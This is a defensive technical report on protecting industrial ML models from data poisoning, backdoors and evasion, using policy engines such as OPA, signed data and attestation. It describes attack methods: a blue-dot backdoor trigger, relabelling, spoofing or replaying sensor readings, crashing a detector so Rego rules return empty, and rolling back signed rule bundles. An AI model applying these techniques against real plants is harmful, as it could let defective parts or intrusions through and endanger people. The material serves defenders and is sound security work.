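# Detecting data poisoning and evasion attacks on industrial AI with security policies

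## Industrial models, the two attacks and what operators are asked to do

Factories and utilities use trained models to inspect products, forecast equipment failures and detect intrusions. An attacker can make such a model give wrong outputs through data poisoning, which corrupts the data from which the model learns, or through an evasion attack, which alters an input to the trained model without changing the model itself. To catch either attack, a plant can run detectors, which give a score or verdict on whether someone has tampered with the data or an input. A policy manager stores the security rules, sets which detectors run and determines the response to their results.

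### What an industrial model does

A trained model is a function that engineers fit to examples from past data instead of writing by hand. An algorithm adjusts the function's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match the examples well enough. The plant then runs the model on new data, and a machine or a person acts on the score or label it produces.

For example, a camera on a production line might photograph each part as it passes. A model trained on thousands of earlier photographs, which people labelled "good" or "defective", gives each new photograph a defect score between 0 and 1. If the score passes a set cut-off, an arm pushes the part into a reject bin.

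Few plants have a collection of recorded attacks, so a model that monitors a water plant for anomalies learns what normal operation looks like instead. Sensors measure pressure, flow, tank levels and chlorine, and send their readings to programmable logic controllers (PLCs), small industrial computers that open valves and start pumps according to a stored program. The plant stores the readings in a database called the historian. From months of these records, the model learns how the readings change together. For example, when a pump starts, flow rises and the tank fills. The model then predicts each reading from the others. The difference between the sensor's value and the prediction is called the residual, and a large one can mean a worn valve, a failed sensor or an intruder.

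Operational technology (OT) is equipment that senses or changes the physical world. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), a guide written jointly by nine agencies from seven countries, sorts the uses of AI by layer of the plant. Sensors supply training data, and some controllers run small pre-trained models for local anomaly detection. Models one layer up check for early signs of equipment trouble, and others use data from the historian to forecast maintenance. Large language models are mostly in the office networks above these layers, often working on data exported from the plant. The camera model and the water-plant model are both in the lower layers, where a wrong output can let a cracked part through or leave an intruder unnoticed.

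### Poisoning, backdoors and evasion

*STARdom* (Rožanec, Zajec and colleagues, 2021), which proposes an architecture for AI in factories, separates the attacks by phase. Poisoning alters the training data so that the model learns badly and later performs badly. Evasion gives a trained model a carefully perturbed input. The phase determines, among other things, what the attacker needs access to and how long the damage lasts.

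Training picks the parameters θ that give the lowest average error on a dataset D. A poisoner replaces D with a slightly different dataset D′, so the plant's own training run produces different parameters θ′, and the attacker never needs to touch the model file. Some poisoners want to make the model worse at everything, which a routine accuracy test has a fair chance of catching. Others want errors on one kind of case, such as cracks beside a bolt hole. If those cracks are rare, the errors hardly change overall accuracy.

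Poisoning can give a model a backdoor, which means the model behaves normally unless an input contains a trigger chosen by the attacker. To plant one in a model that inspects parts, the attacker adds training images with a small mark, such as a dot of blue paint in one corner, and labels them all "good", including those that show defects. The retrained model gives nearly the same outputs as a clean model on ordinary parts but passes any part with a blue dot. An acceptance test on ordinary photographs will miss the backdoor because none of them contains the dot. The attacker has to act twice, first to plant the backdoor and then, perhaps months later, to present the trigger.

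In an evasion attack, θ stays fixed. The attacker looks for a change δ to an input x that makes the model's output for x + δ wrong. The size of δ is limited because a large change would attract attention. With digital access, the attacker can edit the image file between the camera and the model. Without it, the attack is harder because the change must still work under different lighting, focus and angles of the part on the belt. For sensor data, evasion means reporting values the model classifies as normal while the real process does something else.

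| | Data poisoning | Backdoor | Evasion attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the attacker acts | Before training or retraining | Before training, then again with the trigger | While the model is in use |
| What the attacker touches | Stored images, readings or labels | Training data, then a later input | The input, or the object in front of the sensor |
| What the attacker wants | Lasting errors | Errors on command | A wrong output now |
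| On the inspection line | Relabel cracked parts as good | Teach the model to pass parts with a blue dot | Polish or mark one part so that its crack scores low |
| At the water plant | Shift stored readings until a dangerous level counts as normal | Teach the model to ignore one odd combination of readings | Send calm readings while pressure falls |

Attackers' access varies widely. A parts supplier may have no access to the plant's network but handles every part before the camera photographs it. That is enough for evasion and, if the plant trains on photographs of those parts, for some poisoning too. An operator with a login to the labelling screen can change labels but perhaps not images. An intruder on the control network may be able to rewrite readings before they reach the historian. A vendor of pre-trained models can plant a backdoor before the plant has collected any photographs.

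Attackers also differ in what they know. An attacker with a copy of the model can calculate which small change lowers the defect score most. An attacker without one can send many trial inputs and watch the outputs, or train a stand-in on similar data and hope that inputs that fool it also fool the real model. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a European standard, lists query rate limits as one defence for developers who open a model to outside customers. CISA and its partners point out that a central store of plant data also helps attackers, since it allows a more targeted attack on the process. The hardest opponent is the adaptive attacker, who knows the detector and designs the attack to pass it. Detection rates measured on attackers who did not know the detector are a poor guide to how well it catches adaptive ones.

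### How poisoning reaches a model already in use

An attacker can still poison a model after it goes into service. Tools wear, a new supplier's steel reflects light differently, and water demand changes with the seasons. Innocent changes like these are called drift, and a model that isn't updated gets worse as they add up. CISA and its partners list drift among the risks of AI in OT and advise operators to keep refining their models with new plant data. The advice is sound, but each refinement gives an attacker another chance to tamper with the training data.

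Many plants would do this by periodic retraining, in which engineers gather recent data, run the training again and replace the old model. That leaves time for someone to inspect the new data. Online learning shortens or removes that time, because the model adjusts its parameters after each new reading or small batch. An attacker who shifts a water plant's pressure readings slightly each day could cause such a model to treat the new level as normal.

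The third way an attacker can reach the model is through people's corrections. In the STARdom design, a feedback module collects users' reactions to forecasts and to the explanations that accompany them, another module picks the unlabelled items on which a person's answer would help most, and the forecasting model takes in the new labels. Rožanec and colleagues also propose using the feedback to detect possible poisoning and evasion. An attacker who took over a user's account could then use the same channel to feed the model false labels and to mislead the detection. The paper reports no test of this in a working factory. The module that picks items for labelling did not yet exist, most of the other components had not run in production, and cybersecurity improvements were left to future work.

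The example from here on is an invented production line that inspects 20,000 parts a day with a camera model. Engineers retrain the model every month on images with operator-corrected labels. On a typical day the model rejects 200 parts, and an operator checks each one and confirms or overturns the rejection. The operator also checks 100 of the 19,800 passed parts, picked at random. Over a 30-day month the camera takes 600,000 photographs, and operators label 9,000 of them, which are added to the training set.

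The proportions matter more than the totals. An attacker who controls three labels a day has 90 by the end of the month, which is 0.015 per cent of the photographs but 1 per cent of the new training images. A defective part that gets past the model has only about one chance in 200 of being checked again.

The model's verdicts also determine which photographs a person labels. Suppose poisoning makes the model miss one kind of crack. Parts with that crack now pass, and the operator sees very few passed parts, so next month's training set contains fewer photographs of the crack labeled "defective". The next model may then be worse at finding the crack, even if the attacker does nothing more. Engineers could also miss the decline if they compute monthly accuracy from the same 9,000 labels.

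Honest mistakes can do similar damage. A tired operator who clicks "good" too often leaves labels that may look just like an attacker's. CISA and its partners write of "intentional or inadvertent data poisoning", but this report uses "poisoning" only for the deliberate kind. A detector that uses only the labels cannot determine whether the errors were deliberate.

### What attackers have done so far

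The best recent evidence about attackers in industrial plants concerns controllers. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), an advisory NSA issued in August with four other US bodies, describes an ongoing campaign. The attackers use internet scanning services to find exposed or poorly separated controllers, and get in through default or weak credentials. They then run AI-written Python scripts that are built around an open-source library for industrial automation and disguised as monitoring tools. The scripts can read and write a controller's memory, configuration and control program. Critical manufacturing and water are among the most targeted sectors. The agencies think the likely purpose is reconnaissance and preparation for later disruption.

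These attackers use AI to write working scripts with less skill and time, and their target is the controller, not a model.

They matter here because of the write access. Controllers pass readings on to the historian, and a model at a water plant judges those readings and may later train on them. Someone who can overwrite the values in a controller's memory could therefore evade the model by showing it a steady pressure while the real pressure falls, or poison it by shifting the values slightly for weeks before a retraining. The agencies observed read and write operations on data blocks, the areas of memory where a Siemens controller keeps such values. The risk to models is an inference from how plants move data, and the agencies did not report anyone in the campaign attacking a model this way.

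Other reports from 2026 also suggest that attackers can gain access to industrial systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) connects the campaign with earlier US warnings about Iranian hackers, and with reports that suspected Iranian state-backed hackers had targeted water systems in several states. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) describes a test in which the consultancy Booz Allen set AI models to work in an isolated industrial laboratory. The models met every objective in eight scenarios and took just over 16 minutes to get from a breach at the network's edge to the control network. The laboratory was not a defended plant, but plant designers should probably stop assuming that nobody can reach the readings.

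Most evidence on poisoning and evasion of industrial models comes from experiments in which researchers corrupt a dataset or perturb an input and count the failures. The CISA guide and the ETSI standard both tell organisations to include AI-specific attacks in their threat models, but neither cites a case from a working plant. The CISA guide refers security teams to ATLAS, a public catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, but a listing there does not show that anyone has used the technique on a factory.

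A lack of reported cases does not mean that there have been none. ETSI observes that poison in public training data is likely to be discovered after training, "if at all". Plants seem likely to face the same difficulty. If the inspection line performs poorly for a month and has no provenance record (a protected record of where its images came from and what they looked like when the camera took them), its engineers will have trouble telling whether the cause is poisoning or a dirty lens.

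### Laws, standards and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act names both attacks, but its requirements on them do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life and, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. It lists data poisoning, "model poisoning" (tampering with pre-trained components) and "adversarial examples or model evasion". It also requires developers of systems that keep learning in service to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. The inspection line has such a feedback loop, but because its model is retrained once a month, a lawyer might dispute whether it "continues to learn".

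The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties in July 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include critical infrastructure, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products under the safety laws of Annex I. A system whose type is already on the market by the relevant date can stay there without new obligations as long as its design does not change significantly. The recital that explains this exemption does not mention retraining, so it is unclear whether the exemption covers a model that changes every month.

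Many industrial models will fall outside Article 15. The July regulation narrows the meaning of "safety component" and excludes AI that serves only "non-safety related aspects for quality control operations". A camera that looks for scratched paint is clearly outside, but one that looks for cracks in brake parts is harder to classify, because the new definition also covers components whose failure endangers people. AI in machinery has moved to a separate regime, and the Commission must write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028.

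How the Act treats the water plant depends on what its model is for. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page, which accompanies draft guidelines, lists an AI pressure sensor in a water-pressure monitoring system as high-risk, but not a system that monitors an energy grid's network solely for cyber threats. This exclusion is consistent with the Act's preamble, which says that components used solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components (ai-act-law.eu, *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*). A model used only to detect intruders may therefore not be required to resist them itself. The draft examples are also hard to reconcile with one another. Anomaly detection in grid data is high-risk where it supports decisions on critical functions such as shutdown, but not where it flags anomalies for a human operator to check,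 and many real systems do both.

ETSI's standard has no such gap, since it covers AI systems in general. ETSI adopted it on 8 December 2025 and gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to take it over. A standard does not bind anyone by itself, though a customer can write it into a contract. It separates duties for developers from duties for system operators, and a plant that retrains its own model is both. Several provisions bear directly on the inspection line:

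- The plant has to check and sanitise data when it designs the model, and again whenever it revises the model after user feedback or continuous learning. Monthly retraining on operators' labels falls squarely under this.
- It has to keep an audit trail for models and datasets. The documentation should name the sources of training data, including "human or other operational feedback".
- It should be able to restore a known good state, which in practice means keeping last month's model and last month's data.
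- It should analyse its logs for anomalies and unexpected behaviour, with drift and data poisoning as the standard's two examples of a cause, and watch for gradual as well as sudden changes.

ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. The distinction matters to an auditor because the repeated data checks are compulsory for anyone who claims to conform, while log analysis for poisoning is only recommended.

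The CISA guide is voluntary and deals more directly with plant operations. It advises operators to control who can view or modify training data, log the inputs and outputs of AI components, and keep a known good state. It recommends designs that push data out of the control network over designs that give an AI system standing access to it. It also recommends involving people in critical decisions and setting conditions under which the plant falls back to non-AI control. Finally, it suggests training staff to check AI outputs against another source, such as a second sensor or their own observation. This check costs little and works against both poisoning and evasion, provided the attacker does not also control the second source.

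None of the three documents specifies how many attacks a detector must catch or how many false alarms a plant may tolerate. Article 15 leaves the measurement of accuracy and robustness to benchmarks that the Commission is to encourage. CISA and its partners come closest, telling operators to know what false positives to expect and how these compare with the base rate of true ones. On the inspection line, a detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless photographs would raise about 200 false alerts a day, even during months without an attack.

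## How a policy manager evaluates a record

The fullest published design for a factory's policy manager comes from STAR, an EU-funded research project (2021–2023) that also produced the STARdom architecture. STAR puts a layer of security software between the shop-floor machines and the factory's security team. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence in Manufacturing* (Soldatos and Kyriazis, 2021) describes the layer's parts most clearly.

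### One record's path through STAR

Suppose an operator on the inspection line has labelled a photograph "good", and engineers want to add it to next month's training set. Before the camera took the picture, a security officer had written a policy listing the data sources to watch, the settings of the collection programs and the checks to run, and the policy manager had put it into effect.

First, a probe collects the photograph. A probe is a small program that collects data from a machine or database, along with metadata such as the source's identifier and the data's type and format. In STAR's data model, the result is an observation. Each observation has a timestamp and a link to a description of its source. Its value can be almost anything, including another model's output, so the inspection model's defect score could also be an observation. The probe publishes the observation on a shared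 channel, from which other modules read the data they need.

The provenance service comes next. The photograph goes into an ordinary database, and only its metadata goes onto a blockchain, a ledger copied across several computers so that nobody can secretly change an old entry. The entries include data volumes, locations and statistical properties. Soldatos and Kyriazis explain that the photograph is kept off the blockchain because blockchains handle large volumes badly, respond more slowly than databases and don't allow anyone to undo an entry. STAR uses a private blockchain, where only approved participants can write, built on the open-source software Hyperledger Fabric.

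Modules that STAR calls cyber-defence strategies do the checking. Each is a template for detecting one kind of attack, such as poisoning or evasion, and engineers adapt it to their own plant. A poisoning strategy can fetch the statistics that the provenance service sealed when the data was collected and compare them with the statistics of the data about to be used for training. A difference suggests that someone changed the data in between, but the comparison can't reveal a label that was already false when the statistics were sealed.

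The strategy can also use the explanation module, which runs methods such as LIME. LIME estimates which parts of an input mattered by altering the input many times and measuring how the model's output changes. If the model passed a cracked part mainly because of a blue dot in one corner, the explanation might show it.

The finding then goes to the risk engine, which assesses how serious it is for the equipment or model concerned. The engine looks the finding up in a knowledge base of known vulnerabilities and attacks and proposes a response. It may propose changing a probe's settings, for example to collect more data from the suspect camera.

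Finally, when the security team changes the policy, the policy manager reconfigures the probes, strategies and risk engine to match. A policy repository stores the policy files. *Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence Architecture for Industry 5.0 Applications* (Rožanec, Novalija and colleagues, 2022) describes a repository that also links each known vulnerability or attack to suitable defences and mitigations, so an officer worried about poisoned images can look up which ones to switch on.

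A plant doesn't need every module. STAR's blueprint for defending against poisoning connects the machine learning platform, data storage, an attack detection module, the blockchain, the explanation module and the risk engine. A second blueprint, which only validates data integrity, uses little more than the blockchain and the services that give other software access to it. STAR also has a strategy for defending against evasion, but no worked blueprint for it alongside these two. The architecture leaves out physical attacks, so it doesn't seem to cover a supplier who polishes or marks a part before it reaches the camera.

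### Who compares and who decides

In STAR's published architecture, the policy manager determines which defence strategies run, on which data and with what settings. The strategies make the comparisons, and the policy manager never analyses the photograph.

One argument for this arrangement is that a language for writing security rules is poorly suited to comparing a training set with its sealed statistics or running a second neural network over an image, since both take specialised code and a lot of data. Another is that someone has to match defences to data, and a policy manager gives that person one place to do it. In *Towards Robustifying Image Classifiers against the Perils of Adversarial Attacks*, Anastasiou, Karagiorgou and colleagues (2022) tried ten attack algorithms and four off-the-shelf defences on inspection images from a Philips factory. The best defence varied with the attack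 and the dataset, and none covered the whole range adequately.

The drawback of keeping each strategy's cut-off in its own code is that an auditor who wants to know when the plant raises an alert has to read every module. It is also harder to write a rule that combines two signals, such as a slightly odd explanation and a slightly odd sensor reading, because each strategy makes its own decision first.

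In other designs, a policy engine does the final comparison. ONAP, a framework for managing telecommunications networks, has a component that makes policy decisions with Open Policy Agent (OPA), an open-source policy engine. According to OpenSSF's *ONAP POLICY*, users write rules in a policy manager, and the framework checks them for conflicts, stores them in a repository, and sends some policies straight to decision engines. A factory could use a policy engine to compare scores from its detectors with written limits and return "pass" or "review".

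A policy manager keeps the score limits in one short file. Engineers can change a limit without touching the detector, combine several scores in a rule, and keep a single log of every decision. The drawback is that every record has to pass through the policy manager. It depends on each detector to send a complete and correctly named score, and no records are evaluated if it stops running.

A mixture of the two is probably best for the inspection line. The detectors should do the heavy computation and report scores, the policy engine should compare the scores with limits, and the policy manager should control which detectors run and which version of the rules applies. The worked example below uses this arrangement.

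### How far STAR's tests went

STAR's developers built and tested many of its parts, but the published evidence includes very little on attacks. In 2021 the blockchain was at an early stage, and Soldatos and Kyriazis still planned to measure its speed in real factories. A year later Rožanec and colleagues reported that the components of their architecture "were implemented separately" and that nobody had put them into production.

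Their three test cases were demand forecasting, quality inspection and predicting workers' movements, and none involved an attacker. The inspection work used images of logos printed on Philips shavers, and its most relevant result was a reduction in honest mistakes. People missed over 80 per cent fewer defects when the software showed them the most similar labelled image beside the one they were judging, although labelling took 30 per cent longer. Better labels should improve a retrained model. They might also make an attacker's false labels easier to spot, but nobody tested this.

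The study by Anastasiou and colleagues, some of whom also worked on STAR, did involve attacks. It used two Philips datasets, with 592 images of a decorative part and 3,564 images of printed logos. Besides the four defences, the researchers trained a "discriminator" to tell attacked images from clean ones and name the type of defect at the same time. They used a single attack algorithm in each experiment. The paper plots the discriminator's accuracy but gives no recall or false positive rate in its text. Accuracy alone isn't enough to predict the workload on a line where nearly every image is clean, and a discriminator trained on one attack may do worse on another.

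The project's last official summary is more positive. *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, published on CORDIS, the European Union's research results service, covers July 2022 to December 2023. It describes STAR technologies as integrated and deployed across three pilots, with more than eight use cases. It lists the policy manager, "using OPA", as finalised, but does not list it among the technologies that ran in the pilots.

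A second article, CORDIS's *People-first approach helps build trust in manufacturing AI*, describes the three pilots. A Philips factory in the Netherlands tested inspection software that refers uncertain cases to a person, and a German research centre tested robots that move safely around people. The pilot labelled "AI security" took place at IBER-OLEFF, a Portuguese maker of car air vents, where explanations helped operators understand how automation could adapt the line to changing orders. The article mentions no attack on any of the pilots.

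Neither account gives detection rates for poisoning or evasion, though STAR's technical deliverables may. Without those rates, a plant can use STAR to plan which modules to build and how to connect them, but it can't estimate how many attacks the resulting system would catch.

### Open Policy Agent and its rule language

CORDIS doesn't specify what OPA did inside STAR's policy manager. OPA may have evaluated detector scores, or only selected which strategies to run. It can do both because it isn't specific to security, cameras or models. It applies written rules to structured data and returns the result.

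OPA is used mainly in office and cloud software, for decisions such as whether a user may open a file. The program that needs a decision sends OPA an input, usually in JSON, a text format that pairs field names with values. OPA evaluates the input against rules written in a language called Rego and sends back a decision, also as structured data. The decision can be true or false, a word such as "review", or a list of reasons.

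After OPA returns a decision, the program that requested it, called the enforcement point, has to carry it out. On the inspection line, this would be the software that controls the reject arm. Security staff can therefore change a rule without editing the arm's control code, which may need its own safety approval. However, a correct decision has no effect if the enforcement point does not act on it or interprets it incorrectly.

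In 2026, developers also use OPA to check AI agents' actions. Before an agent runs a command or changes a file, the software around it submits the proposed action to OPA as input and proceeds only if the rules allow it. OPA works the same way on the inspection line, except that there it evaluates evidence of tampering instead of a request.

Rego looks unusual to people who know ordinary programming languages because a Rego rule is a statement that holds under certain conditions, and OPA searches for a way to satisfy them. The rule gets its value only if every condition in its body holds. Otherwise the rule is "undefined", which is different from false. This difference causes many of the mistakes in a first set of rules.

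### A record that should go to review

The inspection line can supply a small example. A gauge beside the camera measures the height of each part, and a model of the process predicts that height from the settings of the press. For one part, the detectors produce this record:

```json
{
  "part": "A-20417",
  "model_confidence": 0.97,
  "explanation_distance": 0.62,
  "sensor_residual": 1.1
}
```

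The inspection model is 97 per cent confident that the part is good. The explanation distance measures how far this photograph's explanation is from the usual explanations for good parts. The plant has set the limit for this distance at 0.40. The height residual is in multiples of its normal spread and has a limit of 3. Later sections cover how to compute the distance and choose the limits.

Two lines of Rego are enough to send such a part to an operator:

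```rego
package inspection

review if input.explanation_distance > 0.40
review if abs(input.sensor_residual) > 3
```

The first line names the package, which other software uses to find the rules. Both rules are named `review`, and Rego treats them as alternatives, so only one has to succeed. The function `abs` removes any minus sign from a residual, because a part can be too short as well as too tall.

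The first rule succeeds because 0.62 is greater than 0.40, so OPA sets `review` to true. The second rule fails because the residual of 1.1 is within its limit, but `review` stays true because only one rule needs to succeed. The arm's software receives "true" and moves the part to the review bin.

Neither rule uses the model's confidence, because a successful evasion attack can produce a wrong prediction with high confidence. A high score therefore shouldn't override a strange explanation. The normal residual doesn't override it either, because a height gauge can give an ordinary reading for a part with a painted-over crack.

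### When a field is missing

Now suppose the explanation module crashes, and the same part arrives without its explanation distance:

```json
{
  "part": "A-20417",
  "model_confidence": 0.97,
  "sensor_residual": 1.1
}
```

In Rego, the missing field is undefined, and so is any comparison that uses it. The first rule therefore doesn't fire, whereas in many programming languages comparing a missing value with 0.40 would stop the program with an error. The second rule fails as before, so `review` has no value. OPA's web interface reports success and returns a reply with no result.

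The arm's software determines what happens to the part. If it diverts parts only when the answer is "true", this part goes through. Nobody sees an error, and the log shows an ordinary request with an empty answer.

An attacker can therefore disable the rule without changing it, by crashing the explanation module or overloading it until it times out. A software update can also disable it by accident. If a new version of the module renames the field to `explanation_dist`, the first rule stops firing for every part. The only symptom is a fall in the number of alerts, which a busy team may mistake for an improvement.

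The obvious repair is to give the rule a default. Rego allows this, but the default has to be the cautious answer. Adding `default review := false` would replace the empty reply with a clear "false", and the part would still pass. It is safer to turn the rule round, so that a part has to earn its pass:

```rego
package inspection

default decision := "review"

decision := "pass" if {
    input.explanation_distance <= 0.40
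    abs(input.sensor_residual) <= 3
}
```

Both conditions inside the braces must now hold before the decision is "pass". If either fails, or a field it needs is missing, OPA uses the default and the part goes to review. The complete record also goes to review, because 0.62 is over the limit.

The new version can still pass a record with a missing value, because some programs write a placeholder, such as −1 or the JSON value `null`, instead of leaving the value out. Both placeholders count as less than 0.40 in Rego, which has a fixed order for comparing values of different types and ranks `null` below every number. Adding the condition `input.explanation_distance >= 0` keeps these records from passing.

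The table shows what happens to part A-20417 under each version of the rules. The residual stays at 1.1 throughout, and the arm diverts a part only if it receives "true" or "review".

| Explanation distance in the record | Original alert rules | Pass rule with cautious default | With the lower bound added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | Review | Review | Review |
| 0.20 | Part passes | Part passes | Part passes |
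| Missing | No answer, part passes | Review | Review |
| `null` | No answer, part passes | Part passes | Review |
| −1 | No answer, part passes | Part passes | Review |

A negated condition in a pass rule can let a part through when a field is missing, despite the cautious default. In Rego, `not input.explanation_distance > 0.40` succeeds when the distance is at most 0.40, but it also succeeds when the field is missing, because the comparison is then undefined and `not` succeeds on anything undefined. Deleting each required field in turn from a good record and confirming that the decision changes to "review" finds most such errors.

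Defaults in the rule file don't cover every failure either. If OPA starts without loading the file, the default is missing too, and the reply is again empty. The arm's software should therefore pass a part only when it receives exactly "pass", and divert it otherwise, including when it receives an error or no reply.

### Delay and failing open or closed

If the line runs around the clock, 20,000 parts a day means one part every 4.3 seconds. OPA typically evaluates a few rules in a millisecond or less, so the rules rarely cause delays. The detectors that fill in the record are much slower. An explanation method that runs the model on 1,000 altered copies of a photograph, one after another at 5 milliseconds each, takes 5 seconds, so the next part reaches the camera before the method finishes.

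The plant could buy faster hardware, compute explanations only for some parts, or place the reject arm further down the belt. It could also let parts through provisionally and hold the finished batch until the last scores arrive. Whichever it picks, the arm's software needs a deadline for each decision and a rule for what to do if the deadline is missed.

The provenance service adds its own delay if a decision has to wait for the blockchain. Soldatos and Kyriazis estimate that a factory's ledger must handle several hundred transactions a second and that a private blockchain can manage a few thousand. When they wrote, the public Bitcoin network took about ten minutes to add a block and Ethereum about 15 seconds, so both were too slow. The inspection line would need less than one entry a second. A water plant with 5,000 sensors that report every second would exceed even a private ledger's capacity,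 unless the plant recorded the readings in batches.

A system fails open if it lets things proceed when a check is unavailable, and fails closed if it stops them. If the inspection line fails closed and the policy engine is down for an hour, about 830 parts go to review, where the operator normally checks 300 in a whole day. An attacker who can cause such outages repeatedly may not need to defeat any detector, because sooner or later a manager under pressure will tell the engineers to let parts through. A plant could reduce this risk by running a second copy of the engine and agreeing in advance who may order the switch to failing open and for how long.

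At the water plant, it isn't clear which option counts as closed. Stopping a pump because a score is missing could cause the pressure drop that the operators fear. It is probably better to ignore the model's advice, leave the existing control program in charge and alert an operator. That also fits the CISA guide's advice to set conditions for falling back to non-AI control.

Decisions about training data are easier. If the engine can't check a batch of labelled photographs, the engineers can leave it out and keep last month's model for another day or two. The delay does little harm unless the process is drifting quickly, while a poisoned batch could affect every part the next model inspects. The plant can therefore fail closed when it admits training data and use a less strict rule on the belt.

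### Protecting the rules

Someone who can edit the rules doesn't need to fool a detector. Changing 0.40 to 0.90 in the example, a one-character edit, lets the record with a distance of 0.62 pass. STAR's policy manager would be an even better target because it can switch off probes and defence strategies, so an attacker could stop the plant from collecting the evidence.

The first protection is to treat the rules like any other critical software. Each change should have a named author, a second person who approves it and a version number. The limits need the same treatment even if the plant stores them in a separate data file, since they affect the outcome just as much. Any change that disables a detector or loosens a limit could also trigger an alert to someone who had no part in approving it.

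Version numbers are useful only if they appear in the decision log. OPA can log each decision with its input, its result and the version of the rules that produced it. Suppose engineers raise the explanation limit to 0.65 in March because operators complain about false alerts, and in May a customer finds cracked parts. With versions in the log, the engineers can find every part that passed only under the new limit. They can also run old records through a proposed rule and count how many decisions would change.

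Rules are more likely to conflict as the file grows. If one rule gives `decision` the value "pass" and another gives it "reject" for the same record, OPA returns an error. This is safe as long as the arm's software diverts the part after an error. Checking policies for conflicts before storing them, as ONAP does, catches some of these problems before a decision is needed.

Plants with many machines usually distribute rules from a central server. OPA can download rules and data together as a bundle and require the bundle to be digitally signed. The person or system that releases the bundle signs it with a private key, and each copy of OPA checks the signature with the matching public key. If the check fails, OPA rejects the new bundle and keeps using the old one. This prevents an intruder who controls only the distribution server from loosening a limit.

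But the signature doesn't prove that a bundle is the newest. The same intruder could offer an older bundle, which has a valid signature and perhaps a weaker rule, or could withhold updates. The central system should check which version each machine is running and raise an alert if a version number goes backwards or stays the same after a release. Each machine should also keep its last good bundle on disk. Otherwise, if a machine restarts during a network failure, OPA will have no rules and every reply will be empty.

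The private key should be on a separate system from the distribution server, or an intruder who takes over the server can also sign new rules. Unless an administrator restricts OPA's own interface, software that can reach it may be able to load rules directly and bypass the signed bundles. On the inspection line, the arm's software needs permission only to request decisions.

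## Checking sensor records and the origin of data

Protecting the rules doesn't help if the policy engine receives false records. A plant can catch some false records with checks that don't use the inspection model or the water plant's learned model, so an attacker who has fooled or poisoned either model still has to get past them. Some of these checks establish where data came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Others test whether the readings are physically possible.

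### Signed readings and device attestation

A sensor or machine with its own private key can sign each reading, just as a plant signs its rule bundles. If someone later changes a pressure reading from 3.1 to 4.2 bar, the signature no longer matches. Soldatos and Kyriazis point out that a valid signature shows only that the signer had access to the private key, which makes the named device the likely source. An intruder who copies the key can also produce valid signatures for false readings.

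It matters which device signs the readings, because a signature cannot reveal changes made before signing. In an experiment on a small water-treatment plant, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, connected a malicious device to the network between the sensors and the controller. The network protocol had no authentication, so the device could replace the readings. If the sensors had signed their readings and the controller had checked the signatures, it would have detected the change. If only the controller signed, it would sign the false values. Many older sensors send only an electrical current, so the first device able to sign may be the controller. Controllers can be compromised too, and the attackers in the Siemens campaign could write to controllers' memory.

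A signed reading also needs a timestamp and a sequence number. Otherwise an attacker can record an hour of normal readings and resend them later, when their signatures will still be valid.

Remote attestation checks whether a device is still running approved software. As the device starts, it computes a hash of each program it loads. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. The device stores the hashes in a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that also holds signing keys. When another computer requests a report of the stored hashes, the chip signs one, and that computer compares the hashes with those of the approved software.

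Basic attestation misses attacks on a program that is already running, because it relies on hashes taken when the program loaded. Control-flow attestation can detect these attacks by measuring how the program behaves as it runs. Soldatos and Kyriazis favour property-based attestation for factories, which takes less work because it tests only a few critical properties of each device. But a device that passes every test will still sign a wrong value if someone has tampered with whatever it is measuring.

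### Sealing a dataset

Hashes can protect data as well as software. The inspection line can hash each photograph when the camera takes it, keep the hash where the labelling software can't change it, and compute it again before training. Labels need their own hash, because the operator adds them later. The record for each label should include the operator's account and the time.

To build a Merkle tree, the plant hashes each reading, then hashes those hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) reduces 1,024 rows of water-plant readings to a single 32-byte hash this way, and can still check any one row against it. A plant with 5,000 sensors that report every second could therefore write one ledger entry a minute instead of 300,000.

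STAR's poisoning defence compares sealed statistics instead of hashes. This is useful because engineers often resize photographs or remove duplicates before training, and any such step changes the hash but leaves many statistics about the same.

However, an attacker can change the data without changing the sealed statistics. Suppose someone relabels 45 cracked parts as "good" and 45 good parts as "defective" in the month's 9,000 labels. The number of parts with each label stays the same, as do all the image statistics, but a hash of the label file would change. It is probably best to hash the original files, record each processing step, and rerun those steps on the originals before training. Sealed statistics are then a useful second check for processing mistakes.

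On STAR's blockchain, some nodes endorse each proposed entry, others put the entries into blocks, and every node checks the blocks before storing them.

However, the "organisations" in STAR's network are modules of the same platform, such as the monitoring system and the configuration manager. If one administrator runs all the nodes, that person could probably replace every copy of the ledger. It gives much better protection if a customer, supplier or auditor also runs a node. A plant with no such partner could get most of the benefit from an ordinary log if it regularly sends the log's latest hash to someone outside the plant.

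### Data that was false when first recorded

Hashes and sealed statistics cannot reveal data that was false when the plant sealed it. If a supplier paints over a crack before the part reaches the camera, the photograph is authentic and its hash will match. The same applies if an operator clicks "good" on a cracked part, or if an intruder overwrites a pressure reading in the controller before the historian stores it. In all these cases the signatures are valid, and the sealed statistics match because they include the false data.

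Provenance records are still useful after someone discovers an attack. If engineers learn that an attacker controlled an operator's account for two weeks, they can find and remove every label from that account, then retrain the model. Without the records, they might have to throw away the whole month's data.

A plant can catch false data on arrival only by comparing it with something else. On the inspection line, that might be a second instrument. At the water plant, many of the readings can be checked against each other because physical laws already relate them.

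### Range limits, rate limits and invariants

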